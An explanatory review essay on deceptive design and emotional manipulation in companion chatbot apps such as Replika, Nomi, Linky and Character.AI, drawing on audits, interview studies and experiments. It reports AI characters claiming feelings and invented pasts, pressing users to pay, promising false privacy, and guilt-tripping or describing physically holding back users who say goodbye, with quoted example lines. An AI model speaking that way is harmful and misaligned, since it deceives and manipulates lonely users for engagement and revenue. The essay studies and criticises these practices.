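# Deceptive design and manipulation in companion AI products, and who is responsible for it

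## Companion products and what counts as deception or manipulation

A companion product is a chatbot that a company markets for an ongoing personal relationship, such as friendship or romance. The user writes or speaks to a character with a name, usually a face and a personality, and some memory of earlier conversations. A large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, produces the character's replies. Some users say the conversations ease their loneliness. Critics say the makers mislead users and exploit their attachment to keep them talking and paying. Judging that charge requires both facts about the products and a decision about what "manipulation" means when no person wrote the words, which philosophers disagree about.

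### The products, and how they differ from assistants

Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, find the same core features across companion products. The characters express empathy and adapt to the individual user. They also have an anthropomorphic design, meaning features that present software as having feelings, a body, a past or a life of its own. Companies openly market the products in these terms. Replika's slogan is "the AI companion who cares", and Nomi's makers advertise "an AI Companion with Memory and a Soul".

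*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), an audit of five companion apps, describes how Replika and Nomi centre on a one-to-one relationship. Replika allows a single companion, an animated figure in a room that the user can customise. The app keeps a "diary" for the companion, which strengthens the illusion that the character carries on after the user closes the app. Nomi guides new users through describing their companion in free text, and subscribers can create more than one.

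Character.AI, Chai and Talkie work more like catalogues of characters. In the descriptions collected in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025), Character.AI offers "Millions of user-created Characters and voices", Talkie invites people to create an "AI-Powered Universe", and Chai calls itself a "Social AI platform". Catalogues make it harder to say who is responsible, because another user, rather than an employee, may have written a jealous girlfriend character.

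Many people have an AI companion without using a companion product. For *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT*, Lee, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) studied r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with over 75,000 members, most of whom conduct their relationships through ChatGPT. They also surveyed 43 people and interviewed 13. Participants found OpenAI's changes to models and safety rules more disruptive than the opinions of their friends or the public. They coped by writing instructions to restore their companion's old manner, or by moving it to another platform.

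*A Life of Its Own* (2026) points out that companions and assistants increasingly run on the same architectures, and distinguishes companions by their "relational purpose and the configurations that serve it". Muldoon and Parke instead exclude general-purpose models because the financial incentives behind them are "markedly different". That is a good reason in a discussion of responsibility, though the difference may not last. OpenAI took a step towards the companion business in October 2025 when, as Lee and colleagues note, it announced that ChatGPT would begin to support mature content for users who verify their age.

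### How many people use them

Rauh and colleagues report 16 active companion apps in 2022, 86 in 2024 and 337 in July 2025. The last figure comes from the market-data firm Appfigures and covers only mobile apps that earn money. Appetizer Mobile's *AI companion apps bring in 120m in 2025* (2025) adds that 128 of the 337 were released that year, and that the 337 together earned $82 million in the first half of 2025. This is a small industry by the standards of AI. Muldoon and Parke cite a consultancy's forecast that the companion market will reach about $141 billion by 2030. That is more than a thousand times what Appfigures expected the apps to earn in 2025, so the two figures almost certainly measure different things.

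The time people spend on companion apps is more impressive than the money. Americans spent about 580 million hours on them in the first quarter of 2025, against 330 million on dating and social discovery platforms, according to DatingNews, a trade site that cites the analytics firm Sensor Tower. The site also reports that worldwide time on companion apps more than doubled in the first half of 2026. But Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) projects a similar increase for all generative AI apps, from 17.2 billion hours in the first half of 2025 to 36 billion a year later, so companion apps may simply have grown with the rest.

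Survey results vary a lot with the question asked. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, and Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Americans and AI 2026* that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support. Only 4% used them for companionship, according to Pew's chart *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). A second chart, *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026), shows that 3% used Character.AI and 44% used ChatGPT, so most of the emotional support probably comes from general assistants. *Digital Companionship* (2025) cites research in which around a fifth of ChatGPT users treated it as a social and emotional companion, which fits Pew's figure for emotional support much better than its figure for companionship.

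The most quoted figure comes from a 2025 survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, which Rauh and colleagues cite: 72% had used an AI companion at least once, and 52% used one regularly. Silberling (2026) reported much lower figures from Pew's later survey of teenagers in *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*, with 16% using AI for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. The fairer comparison with Pew's results is the 2025 survey's figure for social and relationship uses, 33%. The 72% counts teenagers who have tried something they would call a companion, so it is weak evidence of how many have a relationship with one.

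### Persuasion, deception, manipulation and dark patterns

Suppose a user tells the character that she is thinking of cancelling her subscription.

Persuasion means giving the user reasons. If a companion character truthfully tells a user that the voice calls she enjoys will end with her subscription, it is trying to persuade her.

Deception means causing or sustaining a false belief, for example about what the companion is or what a payment buys. It is deceptive for the character to write that it spent the afternoon crying over the news, because this did not happen.

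Manipulation means influencing someone by exploiting emotions or biases instead of giving reasons, and it doesn't require a false belief. For example, a companion character might quote a user's old message saying she would never leave. The quotation is accurate, but it influences her through guilt, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) includes among its standard examples of manipulative tactics.

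A dark pattern is a design that steers users' choices, or the information they see, in a way that benefits the maker and harms the user. A companion app can contain one regardless of what the character writes, for example by placing a "renew" button under the character's last message and the cancel option four menus deep in the settings.

These categories overlap, since a dark pattern can also deceive or manipulate, but many dark patterns are truthful. In *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?*, Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer (2021) point out that nagging and "decline" buttons whose wording shames users for pressing them don't deceive anyone. They compared 19 earlier definitions and found that eight required intent by the designer. Their own definition, from the standpoint of individual welfare, covers any interface that changes the choice architecture (the options a person faces and how information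 about them reaches her) "to benefit the designer" and leaves the user worse off.

The definition includes no test of the designer's intent. "To benefit" could be read as a purpose, but Rauh and colleagues rule out that reading by adding the words "regardless of designer intent" when they adopt the definition. The definition does require a baseline, some version of the product that would have left the user better off, and Mathur and colleagues admit that this is hard to specify. One can compare a checkout page with the same page without the trick, but it is less obvious what a neutral version of an AI girlfriend would be like.

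### Does manipulation require an intention?

Researchers can define a technical term like "dark pattern" so that it doesn't require intent. Whether manipulation requires intent is harder to settle, because "manipulation" is an everyday word with moral connotations.

The best-known account that defines manipulation by the manipulator's intention comes from the philosopher Robert Noggle. He holds that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions violate the norms that govern them. A scammer who texts a parent while posing as their child fits this definition exactly. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls Noggle's account the most significant of its type and stresses that the influence must be intentional.

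Defining manipulation as intentional excludes accidental influence. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, a Cardiff University blog essay, describes a man named Daniel who suddenly wants to get drunk and relive a past relationship after another person unintentionally triggers the desire. The desire bypasses his reasoning, but nobody has manipulated him. Wording alone also does not show whether a statement is manipulative. "You promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or an ordinary conversation, and a listener needs to know why the speaker said it to tell which.

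That last example comes from an opponent of Noggle's view. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, agrees that the origin of an influence matters but denies that it has to be an intention to trick. His main case is the automated A/B test. An A/B test gives random groups of users different versions of a product and compares their behaviour, and some tools then install the winning version without anyone's approval. In Klenk's case, a site owner who only wants more sales switches on such a tool, and the winning version contains a dark pattern. Klenk holds that the owner, despite never meaning to trick anyone, may still have acted manipulatively, out of indifference to how the influence works.

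Influence meets Klenk's criterion if it aims at some effect and its means were not chosen in order to reveal reasons to the person. People sometimes shorten this to indifference to the user's interests, which is slightly different. Klenk imagines a digital health assistant that outputs "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal". Its makers might care a great deal about the user's health, but if they chose shame because it works, the message still meets the criterion.

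Klenk can answer that the influence on Daniel had no function. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* explains that an influence can be non-accidental without being intentional, provided it exists because of its effect on people. A "watch next video" prompt meets that condition even if no engineer thought about the particular viewer.

Klenk lists several problems with the indifference view. It needs a fuller account of what revealing reasons involves and a way to detect indifference, for which he suggests comparing a system's actual output with the one it would have given if its aim had been to reveal reasons. The view also risks making every generative AI system manipulative by definition. This risk is acute with companions, because most of what a friend says, such as "Sleep well", reveals no reasons for anything. A workable version would have to apply only to replies that push the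 user towards some act, such as staying, paying or disclosing a secret.

When a user says good night, a companion model may generate a line, written by no person, about how empty the evening will be without her. De Freitas and colleagues tested companion apps for farewells of this sort. On Noggle's account, the line is manipulation only if somebody meant it to work that way, such as a designer who instructed the model to discourage users from leaving. Without such a person, there may be a harm, and perhaps a dark pattern, but no manipulator. On Klenk's account, the answer depends on why such lines remain in the product. They are manipulative if the company, or an automatic process it runs, kept them because they prolonged conversations, even if no employee ever read one. The hard case is a model that merely imitates clingy people in its training text, when nothing has selected the behaviour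 for its effect. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) warns that systems can learn manipulative behaviour without their designers intending it.

Some authors try to keep the intention requirement by finding an intention elsewhere. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) proposes looking to the designer, the purpose of the product, the user, or the foreseeable effects. It infers an aim to create an "actual emotional connection" from Replika's own description. That shows an intention to create attachment, but showing an intention to manipulate takes a further argument. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* instead treats a system's intent as purely functional, with no claim about a mind. It concedes that some criteria for such intent are hard to establish without access to what the system is optimising.

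The indifference view looks more useful for companion products, mainly because an investigator can apply it by checking what the company measured and which version of the product it kept. It is a poor guide to how much blame anyone deserves, since it doesn't distinguish carelessness from malice.

### Three senses of responsibility

Calling someone responsible for a manipulative companion can mean that they caused it, that they are open to blame for it, or that the law can hold them liable. These come apart easily. Suppose an automated A/B test installs the clingy farewell. The engineer who switched the test on helped to cause it, and so did the users whose longer chats decided the result. Nobody would blame the users. The engineer's share of blame depends on what she knew or ought to have checked, and it grows if she read the winning message and left it in place. (How blame divides when many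 people each contribute a little is a problem with its own theories.)

Legal liability does not always follow blame. A court may order the company to pay although no single employee did anything blameworthy, and a founder may deserve blame for a design that no law forbids. Under maritime law, a court can even arrest a ship, hear a suit against the ship itself, and sell it to pay the judgment. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) explains that this rule arose because owners were often far away and hard to hold to account, not because anyone thought ships were conscious. Attributing "intent" to an AI system does not excuse its makers either. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* argues that designers remain responsible for the safety of systems whose behaviour they cannot predict.

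On the belief-based account, manipulative design comes mainly from what founders and designers believe, value and choose. Muldoon and Parke favour the structural account, on which it comes mainly from revenue models, investor demands and competition, and would appear no matter who was in charge.

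## How screens, prices and characters mislead users

The fullest record of what companion AI companies built is the audit by Rauh and colleagues. They opened five apps as new customers would, spent money in them, cancelled, and noted every screen or message that fitted their definition of a dark pattern.

### The audit and its counts

Rauh and colleagues narrowed a list of more than 130 apps to those on Google Play that simulate a relationship and let users customise the character heavily. They then chose the five with the most users: Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky. Paradot helps new users create a character but also steers them towards characters made by other users. HiWaifu is mainly a marketplace of anime characters for role-play. Linky looks like a dating app crossed with a mobile game.

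One researcher followed a three-stage script. First, they opened the app, made an account and created a character. Next, they sent a few exploratory messages and went through everything else available before payment, including the voice and image features, the settings and any shops or minigames. Finally, they bought a little in-app currency and then a subscription, tried the features it unlocked, and followed the steps for cancelling. They also left each app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what notifications arrived and how the character greeted them when they returned.

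The whole team annotated the first-stage recordings to get used to the template. For the later stages, two researchers annotated each app independently, then met to match their notes and record disagreements. The second annotator was there mostly to catch what the first had missed, and the two did not aim for full agreement.

Researchers found 276 dark patterns. Of these, 87 concerned information, such as a missing price or a misleading claim, and 100 concerned choices, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X". The other 89 fitted neither category. They counted 171 instances of anthropomorphic design separately.

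| App | Information | Choices | Other | All dark patterns | Anthropomorphic design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 13 | 63 | 51 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 25 | 59 | 18 |
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 18 | 53 | 19 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 20 | 51 | 58 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 13 | 50 | 25 |

The five apps have fairly similar numbers of dark patterns but vary widely in anthropomorphic design. Linky had the fewest humanlike features and the second-highest number of dark patterns, so a company evidently doesn't need a very lifelike character to manipulate its users.

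The totals, including the figure of 276 dark patterns, count occurrences regardless of severity. A lopsided pair of buttons counts the same as a false statement about what a payment buys. The annotators marked only 7 of the 87 information patterns as obviously false and 18 as misleading. In most of the rest, the app left something out or explained it badly. Just over half of the choice patterns were asymmetric presentation, and about two thirds of those were buttons.

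Annotators disagreed about 23 of the 276 cases, so dropping every disputed one would still leave 253. Nearly half of the disputes fell under "other", a category annotators sometimes used for things they were unsure about. They argued over whether it is a dark pattern to give users currency for inviting friends, or to have a character thank the user after a purchase. Such cases are likely to be hard to judge when nobody can say what a neutral companion would look like.

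Other limits matter more. The walk-throughs were short, so they show what a new user sees but almost nothing about the sixth month of a relationship. They describe the apps as they were in November 2025, and apps in this market change and close all the time. In Linky, the researchers registered as a man looking for female characters, and a user with a different profile might have seen different content. Because the researchers applied their template only to companion apps, their counts can't show whether these apps are worse than an ordinary free mobile game.

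### From sign-up to cancellation

No single app contains every pattern that follows, but together they cover the whole of a new user's path.

Replika's sign-up includes a long survey about mental health and what the user wants. HiWaifu and Linky show sexualised characters on the first screen, whether or not the user asked for them. Linky also suggests turning off any VPN, a tool that hides a user's location and traffic. Across the five apps, the annotators found default settings that lead users to spend money or time, or to give up privacy. Notifications start on, some profiles start public, and a paid chat model may be preselected although a free one exists.

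The characters claim a connection with the user very soon after the first messages. HiWaifu plays an unskippable full-screen video ad every time the user opens a chat.

Companion apps tend to show prices late. HiWaifu and Nomi display subscriber-only features as if anyone could use them, until the user taps one. Paradot shows the user a message that her character is forming memories, but when she clicks to read them, she finds an offer to upgrade. Rauh and colleagues saw some version of this delay in all five apps. It probably works because users decide whether to pay after they have become curious, in Paradot's case about what their companion remembers about them.

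All five apps also have their own currency, coins or gems, which users can spend on items for the character or on more and better generated content. The currency makes it harder for users to keep track of how much real money they have spent, and any left over is worthless outside the app. In Paradot's customisation shop, the white skin tones cost more than any of the others.

Replika, Linky and Paradot give out in-app currency the first time a user opens the app each day. Video game researchers call this "playing by appointment", because the player comes back on the game's schedule. Linky puts the daily reward on the subscription screen, so a user who collects it is likely to see the subscription offer every day. Linky and Paradot also give users currency for switching on notifications. In apps without a daily reward, the nudges to return are notifications or messages from characters saying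 they were worried.

The same three apps assign the relationship a level. Certain actions raise the level and unlock features, including greater "intimacy" with the character, and Paradot awards "relationship points". Few people object when games use points and levels to measure skill, but these apps use them to measure closeness, and the company decides which actions count as getting closer. Rauh and colleagues think this contradicts the industry's claim that companions let people practise realistic social interaction, and they seem to be right.

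Linky comes closest to gambling. It has slot-machine minigames and a "gacha" feature, named after Japanese toy vending machines, in which users spend currency to draw random cards of varying rarity. The annotators could not agree whether not warning users about such mechanics was itself a dark pattern.

Attempts to sell subscriptions were especially common. The annotators logged 15 patterns on subscription pages and 20 in advertisements for subscriptions inside the apps. In Replika, the companion's avatar stands in the background of the payment screen, and the character expresses pleasure when the user buys things for it. The offers were often vague. Some did not state how many images a subscriber could generate, and Paradot promised a companion that would be "smarter, more emotionally aware". Image generation is often a paid feature, but the pictures the researchers generated looked worse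 than the samples in the apps.

Linky, Replika, Paradot and HiWaifu gave no clear information about how to unsubscribe. When the researcher told the characters she was cancelling and deleting the app, most responded with sadness or asked her to justify herself. De Freitas and colleagues had already documented this tactic in companion apps.

Some customers describe the same problems in their reviews. Rauh and colleagues collected 13,984 Google Play reviews and, for each app, read the 20 that most resembled a description of each dark pattern. Reviewers complained that they could not find out what a subscription included, could not cancel, or paid and got nothing. At most nine of the 20 reviews in any set were about the dark pattern they were selected for. The reviews confirm that some users run into these patterns, but they can't be used to estimate how many.

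The audit defines deceptive design without regard to the designer's intent. *AI Companions* (2026), a policy brief from the AI Accountability Lab by seven of the audit's nine authors, treats the decision to include design elements with a known manipulative use as a "sufficient indicator" of intent. This seems right for some screens. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for putting a daily reward on Linky's subscription page, for example. But a developer can also copy a reward calendar from other mobile games without thinking about lonely users. The inference is weaker still for what the characters write. Of the 171 instances of anthropomorphic design, 67 were in the interface, 84 came from a language model, and the annotators could not place the other 20. Developers' own accounts of their paywalls are better evidence of what they intended.

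### The Center for Democracy and Technology's list

Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) wrote *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights organisation. Unlike Rauh and colleagues, who started with what appears on screen, they started with dark patterns that earlier researchers had named on websites, social networks and games. They dropped the ones that could not apply to a chatbot, worked out how the others might appear in conversation, and looked for examples in current products, including general assistants such as ChatGPT.

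This left 37 patterns in five areas. Nine concern data and memory, eight misleading information, four prolonged engagement, seven false social and emotional connection, and nine money. The list covers possible patterns and doesn't measure how common they are. The team had no real case for a few of them. For example, they found no evidence that any company times its sales pitches to a user's vulnerable moments.

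Several of Joshi and colleagues' clearest examples come from companion products. One Replika screen reads "millions have already met their AI soulmates", with smaller text stating that 10 million people have joined. Joshi and colleagues classify this as fake social proof, since joining an app is not the same as finding a soulmate on it. Their example of bait and switch comes from a 2024 complaint by the Tech Justice Law Project. Replika sent a user blurred "romantic selfies" that he could not open without paying, and the character consoled him by saying "maybe someday we'll upgrade to the pro version together", which presents the purchase as something a couple does. Kindroid, another companion app, created social media accounts for its characters, where paying users can post in the companion's name.

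The audit's counts mostly leave out patterns involving data and memory. One such pattern, "Just Between You and Us", falsely suggests that a conversation stays private. The report's example is Meta's assistant, which promised a tester that it would not tell a soul, although a company's staff may read chats. People who confide in a chatbot have more to lose from that promise than people who ask it practical questions. The AI Accountability Lab found that the policies of Linky and Nomi allow the companies to use personal data for "any purpose", and that HiWaifu's policy is ambiguous about whether the company shares conversations with third parties.

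Joshi and colleagues also separate designs that are always wrong, such as sneaky purchases, from designs that become harmful in combination. An attractive avatar may be what the user wants, and a subscription page is normal. Replika's payment screen combines the two, so the user has to decline the offer in front of the companion. An audit that counts patterns one at a time will tend to underestimate the harm from such combinations.

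One pattern on the list, charging people to avoid losing something they already have, had not yet appeared in any chatbot. Joshi and colleagues imagine a company that threatens to erase a companion's memories unless the user upgrades. Video games already use this pattern, and a companion's memory of a two-year relationship matters more to a user than a sword in a game.

### Characters that claim to be someone

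Companion products also deceive users about what the character is. In the audit, the most common form of anthropomorphic design, with 61 instances, was suggesting that the character has inner states such as emotions, desires or hunger. Another 46 instances presented the character as able to act in the physical world, for example by proposing to go out for coffee. There were 15 claims to understand the user's emotions and 11 references to a past life. The remaining 38 instances were of various other kinds.

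Replika's diary may be the clearest case of a character misleading users. Its entries describe what the character "did" and "thought" while the user was away, "living in their world", but the program only responds to what users type. Some entries also seem to prime users to bring up a certain topic or disclose more about themselves. Paradot's character profiles list a job and a home city, as dating app profiles do. Linky is worse in one respect. It also lets users write to each other, and its notifications do not make clear whether a message came from a person or a character, so users can be wrong about whether a human wrote to them.

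A language model can invent a companion's past even if no designer wrote one. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. One woman sent her companion a photo from a trip on which she felt lonely. It recommended a nearby Hunan restaurant, which turned out to exist, and said it had eaten there on a business trip with colleagues. When an autistic user of Kindroid described his family troubles, his companion responded with an invented childhood in which its own family hated that it was autistic. The user felt understood and thought the $40 he paid was worth it. Another participant's companion insisted that its existence was "simply the truth" and not a matter of belief.

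Chen and Hiniker introduce the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that exploit people's impulse to build and maintain relationships, benefiting the product at the user's expense. A sample of 16 volunteers is enough to show that companions make such claims and that some users respond to them, but not how often this happens. Several volunteers also used general assistants such as ChatGPT, so not every example is evidence about a companion company.

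*Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) offers a scale for claims like these. A level 0 machine, such as a robot vacuum cleaner, makes no claim to be like a human. A level 1 system has humanlike features but keeps reminding the user that it is a machine. A level 2 system, such as an exercise coach that writes "I believe in you!", speaks as if it had aims of its own and does not correct the user's impression. A level 3 system claims emotions, desires or a lasting self.

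Companion characters routinely reach level 3. Babel and colleagues would allow level 3 only in rare emergencies, such as talking someone out of suicide, and nearly the whole industry fails that standard. But they can be too strict. They hold that a chatbot hides the truth merely by using a phrase like "I think", which probably doesn't mislead most people about anything important.

### Is a user who knows it is software deceived?

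The companies can argue that they do not deceive adult users, because deception requires a false belief and an adult who downloads something called an AI companion knows that it is software. A page on Replika's help site also states that the character is not sentient. By this argument, the diary does not deceive a user who knows that nobody wrote it.

One reply is based on how such users feel and behave. A participant in *The Fragility of AI Companionship (2026)*, an interview study, said that you know the companion's words may not be real but are "still moved to the point of tears". A man in Chen and Hiniker's study sent his companion photos of the terrible meals at his job, and she answered that she wished she could cook for him. He said that he knows she is virtual, and that she knows it too, but that he still feels deeply moved. *Digital Companionship* describes a 23-year-old who doubted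 that his chatbot was alive but would hesitate to delete the app because it would feel like "killing it".

The philosopher Tamar Gendler describes this gap between belief and reaction with the word "alieve", which means to feel and behave as if something were true, whatever one believes. A visitor on a glass walkway may be frightened despite believing that the floor will hold. PRISM, a group concerned with machine consciousness, applies the term in *The Illusion of Consciousness in AI Companionship* to people who mourned GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that OpenAI retired. Many of them said they were fully aware that it was not conscious, but they grieved anyway. PRISM calls this a subtler kind of deception.

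Manipulation seems a better word for this than deception. An alief is not a false belief, and crying at something unreal doesn't prove that someone was deceived, since people also cry at good films. But Gendler's idea does show that knowledge gives little protection. A character's plea can move a user who believes none of it, and a company that uses that plea to sell him a subscription is manipulating him even though he holds no false belief. Joshi and colleagues likewise argue that dark patterns in general can work on people who are fully aware that they are talking to a chatbot. A law that only requires companies to disclose that the character is an AI will therefore leave much of the problem in place.

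Another reply is that, even if deception requires a false belief, users who know a companion is software can still be wrong about how much it will remember, who reads the chats, and what a premium plan includes. Rauh and colleagues found claims of "infinite" memory, and reviews by customers who had to keep reminding their companions of basic facts. The defence that users know they are buying software weakens the seller's case here, because those users are relying on the seller's description of it.

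Beliefs about care are harder to determine. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (Peters, 2026) distinguishes ten attitudes that may lie behind the sentence "my chatbot is conscious", from pretence through ordinary belief to delusion. Some people say it in play, to fit in with a community, or to give the answer they think survey researchers want, which is a reason for caution about polls in which most respondents call ChatGPT conscious. Others have mixed attitudes and may sincerely deny that a chatbot has feelings, then feel guilty for insulting it. Peters points out that studies have relied on self-reports, so nobody knows how common such mixed attitudes are.

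The woman with the restaurant recommendation is an example of such a mixture. She told Chen and Hiniker that she knew the business trip was "just a story he had made up based on his persona", and she suspected that his unprompted messages were partly the platform nudging her to chat. Yet she apparently still believed in him as a person. She explained that a companion who has become emotionally invested may be more afraid of being ignored than the user is, and that his sense of time depends almost entirely on their conversations. Another participant, whose companion had promised to find her if he ever entered the real world, concluded that "he probably really did love me".

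Marchegiani, cited by Babel and colleagues, argues that people who hold false beliefs about a chatbot's humanity apply the wrong social norms to it, even when they know what it is. We owe something to people who care about us, so a user who half believes that her companion cares may feel that she owes it a reply, or an explanation for leaving.

Replika's marketing describes a companion that "cares", but the company denies on a help subpage that the product is sentient. Peters calls this strategic pretence, because the company suggests that the product has feelings to attract users and is ready to withdraw the suggestion when challenged. He argues that the help page is part of the technique and cannot excuse it.

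The companies' best defence is that all this is fiction and the user chose it. Joel Krueger and a fellow philosopher defend a fictionalist account of how people engage emotionally with artificial agents, in which the emotion is real but its object is make-believe, as when a reader cries over a character in a novel. Peters calls the same attitude imaginative affirmation, in which the user treats the companion's feelings as real within the game but does not plan his life around them. A Replika user in *Digital Companionship* described his world as "make-believe" and said it was not the same as holding hands in a park. Many customers want the illusion, and in the audit's sample of reviews, Rauh and colleagues found remarks about humanlike characters more often in praise than in complaints.

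This defence succeeds for some users. A man who enjoys his companion's diary as a running story, and would laugh if asked whether she really went to the beach, is not deceived by it. Peters's criterion for telling him apart from other users is whether he ever reasons or acts outside the game on the assumption that she has feelings. The 23-year-old who hesitates to delete an app may already be doing so.

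But the defence assumes that users can tell where the story stops, and companion products make that harder. The invented meal was set in a real restaurant. Linky users may not know whether a message is part of the fiction or comes from another customer. Tom Roberts, who develops the fictional view in *Philosophical Studies*, works on the same problem. In a Neuroscience News report on his paper, Vennells describes a related danger. Friendly fictional characters also discuss politics, news and moral dilemmas, and their charm makes people more likely to accept false or harmful claims on these subjects.

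Joshi and colleagues recommend that companies make role-play and simulated emotion something users switch on, with a clear notice that it is fictional. This would make the argument that users chose the experience much more convincing than it is now, when characters start pining for users within the first few messages. Even then, a man who agrees to pretend that his Replika adores him has not agreed to let the company use the character to sell him things for real money.

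## Emotional pressure in conversation

A companion's affection can earn a company money even when the character isn't selling anything. Users who stay longer tend to bring in more revenue through advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, and a character can make it awkward to leave. The main evidence that characters do this comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a working paper in which Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues counted goodbyes in chat logs, audited six apps and ran three experiments.

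### How often users say goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing it, though they close a search engine without a word. The goodbye is useful to a company that profits from long sessions because it is what De Freitas, in the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), calls "a voluntary signal that you're about to leave the app".

De Freitas and colleagues searched three sets of conversations for 60 farewells such as "goodbye", "gtg" and "ttyl". At least one appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot online since 2008. At least one also appeared in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellness companion, and in 11.8% of 2,198 conversations from an earlier experiment in which 314 people talked to a companion every day for a week.

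Longer conversations were more likely to contain a goodbye, and on some platforms more than half of the longest ones did. The researchers conclude that more engaged users are more likely to announce that they are leaving. However, they searched whole conversations, so part of the increase may be due to longer ones offering more chances for a match. None of the logs came from Replika, Character.AI or the other large commercial apps, so these figures are only a rough guide to how often those apps' users say goodbye.

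### The audit of six apps

De Freitas and colleagues then tested how companion apps respond to a goodbye. GPT-4o played the user in every conversation, although the paper's abstract uses the phrase "real farewells". It opened with a question or a casual comment and exchanged four pairs of messages with the character. The researchers then sent a stock line such as "I think I'll log off now" and saved the reply. They did this 200 times in each app, with a new account or a fresh conversation each time.

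Two of the authors read the 1,200 replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. In a "premature exit" reply, the character suggests that the user is leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?"). In a "fear of missing out" reply, it offers a reason to stay, such as a selfie it just took. In an "emotional neglect" reply, it claims that the user's departure will hurt it ("I exist solely for you, remember?"). The character may also press for an answer ("Why? Are you going somewhere?") or carry on as though the user had not said goodbye. The last tactic is physical or coercive restraint, in which the character describes grabbing the user by the arm and says the user is not going.

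PolyBuzz had the highest rate of manipulative replies at 59%, followed by Talkie (57%), Replika (31%), Character.AI (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%). Flourish produced none. The paper's main figure, 37.4%, is the average without Flourish, and including Flourish lowers it to about 31%. The abstract gives 43%, which matches neither average.

The two coders agreed almost perfectly about which replies fitted the categories, but their agreement doesn't establish that every category amounts to manipulation. A polite host also says "You're leaving already?" to departing guests, and replies of this kind, labelled "premature exit", made up about a third of those coded as manipulative. Without them, at least 246 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps, or roughly one in four, would still be coded as manipulative. About one reply in twenty described the character physically holding the user back.

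This kind of audit measures how often a new user would get such replies. Four exchanges are too few to form a bond, so De Freitas and colleagues reasonably conclude that the pleading is default behaviour. They can't tell from these data what a character writes to someone who has talked to it every night for a year.

The study included Flourish as a contrast. Flourish is a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social purpose besides profit, and at the time it had no advertisements or premium add-ons. The researchers correctly predicted that it would not manipulate users who tried to leave. It gave no manipulative replies in 200 attempts, so the true rate under these test conditions is probably below about 1.5%. A companion app can evidently let users leave without manipulating them, but Flourish differs from the others in both purpose and business model, so the comparison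 can't establish which of the two explains the result.

### What the replies do to people who want to leave

De Freitas and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,161 adults to test whether such replies work. Each participant chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion the researchers had built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers then used a pop-up to tell participants that the required time was over and ask them to send one of three ready-made goodbyes. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative lines from the audit, assigned at random. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

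| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent afterwards | Words written afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 2.5 | 16 |
| Fear of missing out | 16% | 3.60 | 17.4 | 98 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 13% | 1.59 | 16.1 | 63 |
| Pressure to respond | 20% | 1.46 | 13.8 | 55 |
| Premature exit | 34% | 0.98 | 10.5 | 43 |
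| Emotional neglect | 21% | 0.93 | 9.9 | 42 |

The last three columns are averages per participant. The experiment did not test ignoring the goodbye, a tactic that appeared in 3% of the manipulative replies in the audit. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies contained more than one tactic.

All five manipulative lines kept people talking longer than the neutral farewell did. The paper's best-known claim, that manipulative farewells increase engagement "by up to 14×", comes from the fear-of-missing-out line, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." On average, participants who received it sent 3.37 more messages and stayed 82 seconds longer than those who received the neutral farewell. The increase in messages is more than 14 times the neutral group's average of 0.23, a large multiple because hardly anyone wrote anything after a neutral farewell. The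 other tactics had much smaller effects. "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" brought the average to just under one message.

The experiment is good evidence that the wording of a reply changes what people do next, because participants were randomly assigned the replies they received. It is weaker evidence that manipulation causes the difference. The neutral reply, "Goodbye and take care. I hope you have a calm and peaceful day", closes the conversation, whereas the promise of one more thing invites an answer. A harmless question, such as whether the user would like a reminder tomorrow, might also have drawn a few extra messages, but the experiment didn't test one. Participants also said goodbye because a pop-up told them to. Most probably did want to finish, given how quickly they left after a neutral reply, but delaying a prompted goodbye isn't quite the same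 as resisting someone's own decision to leave.

### Curiosity, anger and politeness

Users might stay because they are enjoying the conversation, and it would be odd to object to that. De Freitas and colleagues therefore asked participants how curious, angry and guilty they had felt when Jessie's reply arrived, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. They then used mediation analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor, in this case a feeling.

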